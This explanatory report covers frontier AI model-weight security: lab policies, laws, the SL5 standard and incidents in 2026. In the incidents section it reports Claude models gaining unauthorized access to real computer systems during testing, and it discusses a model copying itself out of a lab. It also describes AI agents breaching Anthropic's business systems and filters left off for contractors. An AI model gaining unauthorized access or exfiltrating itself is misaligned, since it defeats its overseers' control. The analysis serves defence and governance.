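The policies that other leading developers adopted or revised in 2025 show how differently they described the same problem.

| Developer and policy | Security terms |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give major help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. |
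| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Requires a set of security controls for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI would halt development until it had defined adequate protections. |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | States that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Restricts access to its most dangerous models and protects them against theft. At the highest risk level, this applies as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. |

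Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's security levels. For models that could help with biological weapons, it recommends SL2, which is meant to stop individual professional hackers and is weaker than the ASL-3 standard Anthropic requires, which is meant to stop organized criminals. For AI research, it recommends SL3 and SL4 to the field as a whole. Google DeepMind warned that one company's security would achieve much less if others did not follow, and Anthropic took a similar position five months later.

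OpenAI described good practices, such as restricting access, encrypting data and hiring independent auditors, but did not specify which attackers they should stop. The policy is useful to a security team, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is aiming for SL2 or SL4. OpenAI kept a commitment to halt at the highest level, but reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

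xAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's on paper, because it makes no exception for the most capable non-state groups, but xAI gave much less detail about how it would keep it. Meta's condition of commercial practicability lets the company weigh the cost of protection against its own business interests.

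## Government rules and the attempt at a nation-state security standard

Anthropic could rewrite its security promises in 2026 partly because no American law set a minimum level of protection for model weights. Governments had discussed the problem since 2023, but most of their measures call for labs to describe their security without specifying how strong it must be.

### What governments have required

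In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, and run programs to detect insider threats, but they faced no penalty if they broke the promise.

That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the federal government who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. The order only required reporting, so a lab with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

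| Measure | What it asks of labs | Protection or disclosure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Protection, but only as a promise | Never legally binding |
| US executive order (October 2023) | Report how they protect the weights of very large models | Disclosure to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
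| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Nothing. It tells federal agencies to help developers resist hackers and insiders, and to write standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers. | Neither | Government policy, not law |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI (code published July 2025) | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models. Companies that sign the code also report their measures to the EU's AI Office. | Both | Duty began in August 2025. The Act allows fines from August 2026. |
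| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Disclosure, plus whatever protection the company promises | Took effect in January 2026 |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these measures that sets a legal standard of protection, and it requires "adequate" protection. Companies can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. OpenAI's safety policy had not specified this. The code covers state attackers only if the company expects them, so a lab could probably satisfy it with security close to RAND's SL3.

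California lets each company choose its own standard and then holds the company to it. A large developer that breaks its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks modest. The law also requires reports of serious incidents, but the theft of model weights qualifies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the lab would not have to report the theft under that rule.

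A lab could therefore comply with both laws and still be an easy target for a state. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the EU code and partly on the California law. METR warned in the draft that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### How other industries enforce security

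Other industries have had to protect dangerous or sensitive assets for decades. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electric grid, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards.

They found three reasons for such rules. In the electric grid, one careless utility can endanger the whole system. At a nuclear plant, a security failure could hurt the public more than the owner, so the owner has too little reason to prevent it. Government contractors hold secrets that belong to someone else. Frontier labs are most like nuclear plants, although Anthropic's argument that the least careful developer endangers everyone is closer to the reason for grid rules.

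Mitch and colleagues concluded that effective enforcement needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. Each industry offers a warning about what happens when one of these is weak:

- The electricity industry ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize them.
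- The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.
- Some scanning tools for checking payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

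The last example is especially worrying for AI because attackers' tools can change within months. A regulator that updated its rules every ten years would be enforcing protections against outdated attacks.

The RAND team outlined four ways to apply these lessons to AI developers.

| Approach | Who takes part | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress creates mandatory standards, with inspections and penalties | Every developer of high-risk models | High, including protection against states | High |
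| The government buys AI only from developers it has authorized | Companies that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies its members | Companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with help from the government | Companies that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues thought strict government standards might be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger was smaller. They could not determine which existing system produces the best security, because companies publish too little about their performance. They also interviewed only 17 people, few of them current employees of AI labs.

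### Nevo's national sprint

SL5 would require equipment that does not exist yet, so even a strict law could not make a lab install it. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Sella Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national effort to develop what is needed.

Nevo thought companies had too little commercial reason to do this alone. For example, a foreign state might secretly alter a model so that it failed in wartime, but this would not hurt the developer's profits until a war began.

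He divided the work into software, hardware, people, buildings and shared security services. The NSA would help labs audit their software, which can run to billions of lines of code. Government research agencies would pay for tamper-resistant chips and might release some protective technology they had previously withheld. Officials would also design ways to screen lab employees, which might require exceptions to employment law. There is already a precedent for such screening in nuclear regulation.

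Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems with methods that commercial testers cannot legally or practically use. They would exploit undisclosed software flaws, try to enter buildings, and test whether an employee's login was enough to steal a model.

The most expensive part would be the data centers. Nevo wanted the government to start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that ran only finished models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it was. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

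### The SL5 Task Force

A nonprofit group has begun some of this work without waiting for a government program. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. In a talk that May, *Security* (2025), Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. By March 2026 its technical group had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. A separate group of executives advised on strategy.

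In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They also thank Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 80,000 Hours career review in 2023 and had since joined Anthropic. They note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the standard.

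The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants labs to complete the slow preparations in advance so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to operate at that level all the time.

If a lab waits for proof that it needs the protection, its model will be less protected during the six months it takes to switch. For example, if a model became able to automate most AI research in January and the lab decided to switch that month, a thief would have until July to steal the model from a less secure system. To avoid this gap, the lab would have to predict the breakthrough and begin early.

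The date may also be too late if Anthropic's fastest forecast for automated research, early 2027, is right. The organizers say on the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a change of course, labs seem likely to reach automated AI research before SL5.

### Starting with what takes longest

The task force released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. It has 43 controls, or security requirements, in 10 families such as physical protection and personnel security. The team wrote them as additions to a catalog that many high-security organizations already use, published by the US standards agency NIST. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so it leaves out many others that SL5 would need.

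Chips are the clearest example, because their security features have to be designed in before manufacturing and cannot be added later. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an intruder controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully do this, because they depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory separate, and Nvidia does not claim to protect them from physical attacks. A lab that wants better chips in 2029 therefore has to persuade a supplier to start designing them well before then.

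Buildings also take time to construct. The standard borrows from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls must block sound and electronic signals, windows are generally forbidden, and people enter through a pair of doors that cannot both be open at once. Nobody may bring in a wireless device or work there alone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published a month earlier, also treats data centers for frontier models as a distinct kind of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place.

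The third slow task is vetting staff. Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. All employees would complete a private version of the government clearance form, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. The company could use only information that private employers can legally obtain, and the team is unsure whether this would be enough to find a spy or whether the government would have to help.

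Inside the secure buildings, the lab would run a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated sections called Weight Enclaves, where only approved code could run. This would prevent the lab from offering a protected model to the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept that limit because they expect the most valuable models to be used for research inside the company. The standard therefore suits a model that a lab has decided not to sell, but not the services that earn labs most of their money today.

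### One control in detail

Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware that limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. Anthropic already limits outbound data, but the SL5 control is meant to make stealing the weights over the network impractical even if nobody notices the attempt. It works only if the weights are much larger than the output that researchers need. The task force does not set a specific limit, since each lab would choose one to fit its models and its expected attackers.

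An invented example shows how tight the limit might be. A model's weights fill 2 terabytes, but a thief could compress them to 500 gigabytes. To make the theft take at least two years, or about 63 million seconds, the lab must limit outgoing data to about 8 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 2,000 tokens of text.

If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, that limit allows only 40 copies to work at full speed. The lab can run more copies by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its conclusions. If nine-tenths of the text is intermediate reasoning, the same limit allows 400 copies. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model send out only general plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

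Training is harder to fit within the limit. Labs may want to train one model across several data centers, which must exchange large amounts of data. Under the standard, a Weight Enclave must stay in one building and cannot connect directly to another. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. The team mentions moving drives between sites once a day, but calls this speculative and acknowledges that training across several sites may not be feasible.

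### No announced adopters

No frontier lab has announced that it has adopted the standard. A lab could not reach SL5 by following version 0.1 alone, because the draft omits many necessary measures and some of the required chips may not be available in time.

According to Thiergart's biography at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, her team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. Anthropic has tested its own small prototype of work under extreme security, but has not described it as an implementation of the SL5 standard. The labs' everyday protection remains much weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below SL3.

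### The cost to research

Many people in the industry fear that strict security would slow research. Mitch and colleagues add that it could favor large companies, which can more easily afford it, and help competitors in China that face weaker rules. The fear of slower research seems reasonable, given Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks.

Nevo replies that preparing for SL5 does not by itself slow anyone down. That is mostly true of researching better chips and designing a secure building. But the preparations cost money, and a lab would still slow down once it switched to SL5. His reply is a good reason to prepare, but it does not settle when a lab should switch.

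A stronger reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that speed is worth little if a rival can steal the result. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) makes the same argument against racing to build an automated researcher.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how likely theft is and how much security would reduce it. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead, a theft would erase its lead, and strict security would delay it by 3 months. If security cuts the chance of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent, the lab's average lead rises from 6 months to about 8. If security cuts the chance from only 20 percent to 10 percent, the average lead falls from 9.6 months to about 8. People who agree on how much SL5 would slow a lab may therefore still disagree about SL5 because they differ on how hard foreign states are trying to steal from the labs.

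### Less outside scrutiny

Strict security also keeps out people who might find a lab's mistakes. Under the SL5 standard, someone without the highest company clearance could enter a secure area only if escorted at all times. An independent researcher might have trouble getting in at all, and the lab would decide whom to trust.

The labs' handling of a recent discovery raises a similar problem. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods.

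A mathematical finding, like any short insight, is hard to guard. Even if a lab kept the finding secret, someone who stole the model might be able to make the same discovery again, so labs have good reason to protect the model as well.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of these flaws is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. Outsiders also had trouble judging the danger. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

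The case for secrecy is unusually strong here. Publishing the methods could help attackers before the rest of the world has replaced its vulnerable systems, and other organizations can start switching to newer encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind. Both labs plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Once most systems have changed, there will be less reason to keep the findings secret.

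A lab's training methods and safety problems have no such end date. A lab that hides evidence that its model is dangerous protects itself while putting the public at risk. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight of advanced AI now that governments see it as a strategic asset. Vetted inspectors could examine a model inside a secure building and publish their conclusions without revealing how to copy it. This would reduce the conflict between security and scrutiny, provided the lab could not choose only friendly inspectors or block an embarrassing report.

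### More state control

The last objection, which Yudkowsky raised in 2017, is that an organization able to provide military-grade protection might take control of the project it protects. Nevo's plan for government-owned data centers raises this concern, because a government that owned the building and decided who could enter would have a great deal of power over the lab inside.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat lab security as a matter of national security and not leave it to private businesses. Companies have no intelligence service of their own and cannot investigate a foreign spy as a government can.

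As a compromise, the government could warn labs about particular threats, run background checks and carry out test attacks, while the companies kept their buildings and models. Officials would have less control than if the government owned the labs, although it could still use background checks to keep out people it disliked.

The SL5 standard leans toward private control. A company's own chief security officer would certify that its buildings met the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such a certificate would mean much. A government inspector would be more independent of the company, but could also gain the power to decide whether the lab may operate.

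## Incidents and outside assessments in 2026

No law requires frontier labs to prove to an inspector that they can keep out a particular class of attacker, so outsiders have to judge the labs' security partly by their security incidents. In 2026, OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a room its executives used. Anthropic published internal files by mistake, unauthorized people used one of its most capable models, and intruders got into its business systems. Neither company found any sign that someone had copied its model weights.

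### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for hidden microphones found one behind a television in a conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device about two days earlier.

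The company told Forlini that the recorder was sophisticated and could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring. But a device in the FBI's photographs is marked with the name of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists, so the equipment alone doesn't suggest that an intelligence service was involved.

OpenAI called in the FBI and used its own AI models to help identify who had planted the device. Investigators accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. They allege that he went back to the room on October 5 and checked behind the television, and that at about the same time he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, the day OpenAI fired him. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.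 He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

The search for microphones found the device within two days. OpenAI has not said how often it checks the room. If the team searched once a month, and the device was equally likely to have been planted on any day, the chance of finding it that quickly would be 2 in 30, or about 7 percent. With weekly searches, it would be about 29 percent. The team therefore either searches often or was lucky.

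Other defenses did less well. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when the device was planted. Cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. There is no sign that anyone questioned him before the team found the recorder.

His alleged return on October 5 is harder to interpret. Forlini calls it a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI said it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It also said it agreed on the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. It did not say when the restrictions began. If they were in force by October 5, they failed to keep him out of the room where he had allegedly planted the device. If they began later, OpenAI may have let him return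 on purpose, since it had already added a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But the microphone put conversations at risk, and those can reveal valuable insights. As of mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything leaked, but the device had been in place for about two days and could send data out.

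Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. They also said that the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and son's original tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them a different flight. His lawyer replied that this man was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, an offer that Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank check.

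Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then released him on a $1 million bond on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His trial will start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网.

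If the allegations are true, an ordinary employee was able to plant a recorder among OpenAI's executives. The case has not yet established who, if anyone, would have received the recordings.

### Anthropic's accidental disclosures in March

Anthropic's first two lapses of the year happened without an attacker. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone with the technical knowledge could obtain close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website. The publishing system made files public by default, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them private.

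Many of the files were discarded images and logos, but one draft described an unreleased model, Mythos, as the most capable Anthropic had trained. The company secured the files after Fortune alerted it. It blamed human error and said the drafts did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

Within days Anthropic also published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the release contained around 500,000 lines. The code is the layer around the model that tells it how to use other software and limits its behavior. A competitor could study this layer to improve its own product, but would not get the model.

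Anthropic called the release a packaging mistake, "not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought that several checks should have prevented one person's mistake from exposing the whole codebase. He also suspected that someone had bypassed the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards themselves failed to stop the release, which may be just as serious. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so the company had had a year to prevent a repeat.

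The two mistakes are weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights, which it keeps behind much stricter controls than its website. They are better evidence about the security of its code and insights, which many more people handle. A lab that can stop a criminal gang may still disclose its work by accident if nobody checks what it publishes.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead it gave access to more than 40 technology companies and other institutions so they could use the model's hacking ability for defense, according to Tech Brew (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorized people had been using the model since the day of the announcement. A source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model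 accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story.

The Next Web reported that the group met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no effect on its own systems.

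In August, Anthropic published a risk report that also describes unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes this use without linking it to the Discord group. The two accounts overlap a good deal.

| | Press accounts in April | Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A handful of members of an online group, at least one of them a contractor's employee | A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic |
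| Duration | From April 7 until at least Bloomberg's article on April 21 | Several weeks in all, with Mythos Preview available for about two |
| Discovery | The group showed Bloomberg its access | Someone outside the company sent a tip in April |
| Damage | No evidence of effects beyond the contractor's environment | Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks |

The press account and the report probably describe the same event, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. April 7 to April 21 is exactly two weeks, and Bloomberg's questions could have been the outside tip. The accounts differ mainly in who used the model. The press described an online group that included a contractor, while the report describes several contractors and does not mention a group. One account also refers to evaluating models and the other to labelling data, though a single vendor may do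 both. If the events were separate, outsiders got into the same restricted model through contractors twice in one month.

Anthropic reported that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mythos Preview had already been available for about two weeks, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. Anthropic lacked a way to notice the access without an outsider's help.

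Using a model without permission is also less serious than stealing it, because Anthropic still controlled the model and could shut the group out. But protecting the weights would not have stopped the group, because it got in through a contractor's legitimate access.

Over the summer, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing. Researchers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. The incidents did not involve theft, but they are relevant to the fear that a model might one day copy itself out of a lab, because a lab that wants to prevent that has to know which of its test systems can reach the outside world.

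### Cathedral's intrusion in October

In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules that its bug bounty program sets for outsiders looking for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both agree that the agents got in, and they disagree mostly about whether Cathedral should have done this and how much it mattered.

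They may also see the detection differently. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, Anthropic said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. "Some" could mean anything from one suspicious login to most of the intrusion. The summary also reports that Anthropic closed the access the same day.

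A lab can protect its personnel records much less strictly than its weights, so getting into the records does not show that anyone could get into the weights. But business systems are worth guarding too, because staff discuss research in messages, as they did in the OpenAI forum that a hacker read in 2023, and a foreign intelligence service could use salary records to decide whom to bribe. The speed also suggests that AI is making RAND's classes of attacker, which are based on people, time and money, harder to apply.

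### Copying a model without stealing it

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which does not involve taking the other model's weights.

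The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a November Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same article, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their account, because the American view strengthens the case for restrictions and the Chinese view gives more credit to Chinese engineers.

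Guarding the weights doesn't stop a company from collecting a model's answers. Suppose the company wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is 4 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. A limit of 1 megabyte a second on outgoing data would delay the theft of a 2-terabyte weights file by about 23 days, but it would let all the answers through in 67 minutes. The company also doesn't need to hurry or hide the transfer, since the lab's service is meant to deliver answers. If it spreads its questions over thousands of accounts, each may look like an ordinary customer.

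A lab can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, limit how much each customer can ask, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures can also inconvenience honest customers. The only complete protection is not to offer the model to outsiders, which the SL5 standard would require for models in its most secure enclosures.

Distillation also gives the copier less than theft does. The new model learns only from the answers it is trained on, and the copier needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability of the original at once. For a company trying to catch up commercially, distillation may be good enough, and it is cheaper and less risky than a break-in. Distillation is less useful to a group that wants a dangerous ability the lab has blocked, because the lab's model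 refuses to give the answers the group would need to train on.

### Estimates of the labs' security levels

A few people have tried to place the labs on RAND's scale. In her talk *Security*, dated May 30, 2025, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some labs were much further behind. She said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". Her task force included people from across the industry, so she probably knew more than most outsiders, but listeners had to take her estimate on trust.

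A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier labs broadly at SL3 but identified some measures that go further. For example, Anthropic allows only approved software to run and limits outgoing data, though it enforces that limit in its network rather than in the special hardware that SL4 requires. More recently, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

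Together, these estimates suggest that the leading labs gained up to one level in a year or so. That is plausible, given how many people they hired and the security measures Anthropic installed for ASL-3. However, the estimates come from different people, who may have applied RAND's definitions differently and may have talked to the same few insiders. A modest improvement could also soon be inadequate if AI makes attackers more capable.

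The SL3 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the incidents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* itself describes Anthropic's lapses in the spring as evidence of a "low baseline security posture". RAND's levels apply to a particular system, not a whole company, so both judgments can be right if Anthropic guards its weights much better than everything else. But SL3 requires a lab to stop insiders. In April a contractor's access reportedly let unauthorized people use Mythos Preview, and in September an engineer allegedly planted a recorder at OpenAI.

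Several groups could check the estimates more thoroughly. A lab's own security staff know the most, but they are judging their own work. Cloud companies can inspect the data centers they run. Professional testers can attack a lab's systems with its permission, though their contracts usually require them to keep the results secret. An intelligence agency could run a more realistic test, and might learn through its own spying, before the lab noticed, that another country had stolen a model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to describe their security to the AI Office, which could compare the descriptions.

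The public checks so far, such as the outside review of Anthropic's ASL-3 design and the usual industry audits, fall far short of attacking the finished system with the resources of a criminal syndicate and publishing the result.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not done so by August. Anthropic gave one of its own Claude models access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the August report. After 24 minutes, Claude called the report largely faithful but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but Claude is its own product and so not an independent auditor. The review also assessed only whether the report was fair, without testing whether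 Anthropic's security could keep out a thief.

### What incidents can show

More incidents became public in 2026 than in 2023, but the labs' security did not necessarily get worse. The public learns about a break-in only if someone notices and discloses it. For example, a lab might have 10 break-ins in 2023, notice two and disclose one. In 2026 it might have only five, but notice and disclose four.

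OpenAI's recorder is a good example, because a lab without a team to look for microphones would have had no incident to report. OpenAI was also more open about the recorder than it had been about the 2023 break-in, though it could hardly have kept the matter quiet once the FBI had made an arrest.

Comparing labs is even riskier because they disclose different amounts. Anthropic appears most often in the list for 2026 partly because it publishes long reports about its own failures. A lab that publishes nothing comparable may look safer only because outsiders know less about it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures alarming but on balance thought slightly better of the company for making them, assuming it had not left out the worst.

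Outsiders helped bring Anthropic's own incidents to light, which reflects less well on the company. Fortune told it about its unpublished files, a post on X revealed the Claude Code leak to the public, an outsider's tip exposed the misuse of Mythos Preview, and Cathedral reported its own intrusion. Anthropic says it caught part of that intrusion itself. Four cases are too few to measure how good its monitoring is, and the public is more likely to hear about incidents that outsiders found. But a spy, unlike a journalist or a friendly researcher, would not report what they found.

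A lab can also fail to keep the records it would need to discover a problem. The August report revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for people who rated or tested Claude's answers through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so reviewers had no record of them. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model and found no clearly concerning misuse, but still concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

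That case involved misuse, not theft, but the same problem affects any claim that nobody has taken the weights. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign state stole a lab's weights this year, and the lab then reports that it has seen no sign of theft. If the lab's monitoring would catch such a theft 20 percent of the time, the expert should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. If it would catch the theft 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the value of a real lab's statement also depends almost entirely on how well its monitoring detects that kind of attacker. Nobody outside the labs knows how well their monitoring would detect theft by the most capable states, and the labs may not know either.
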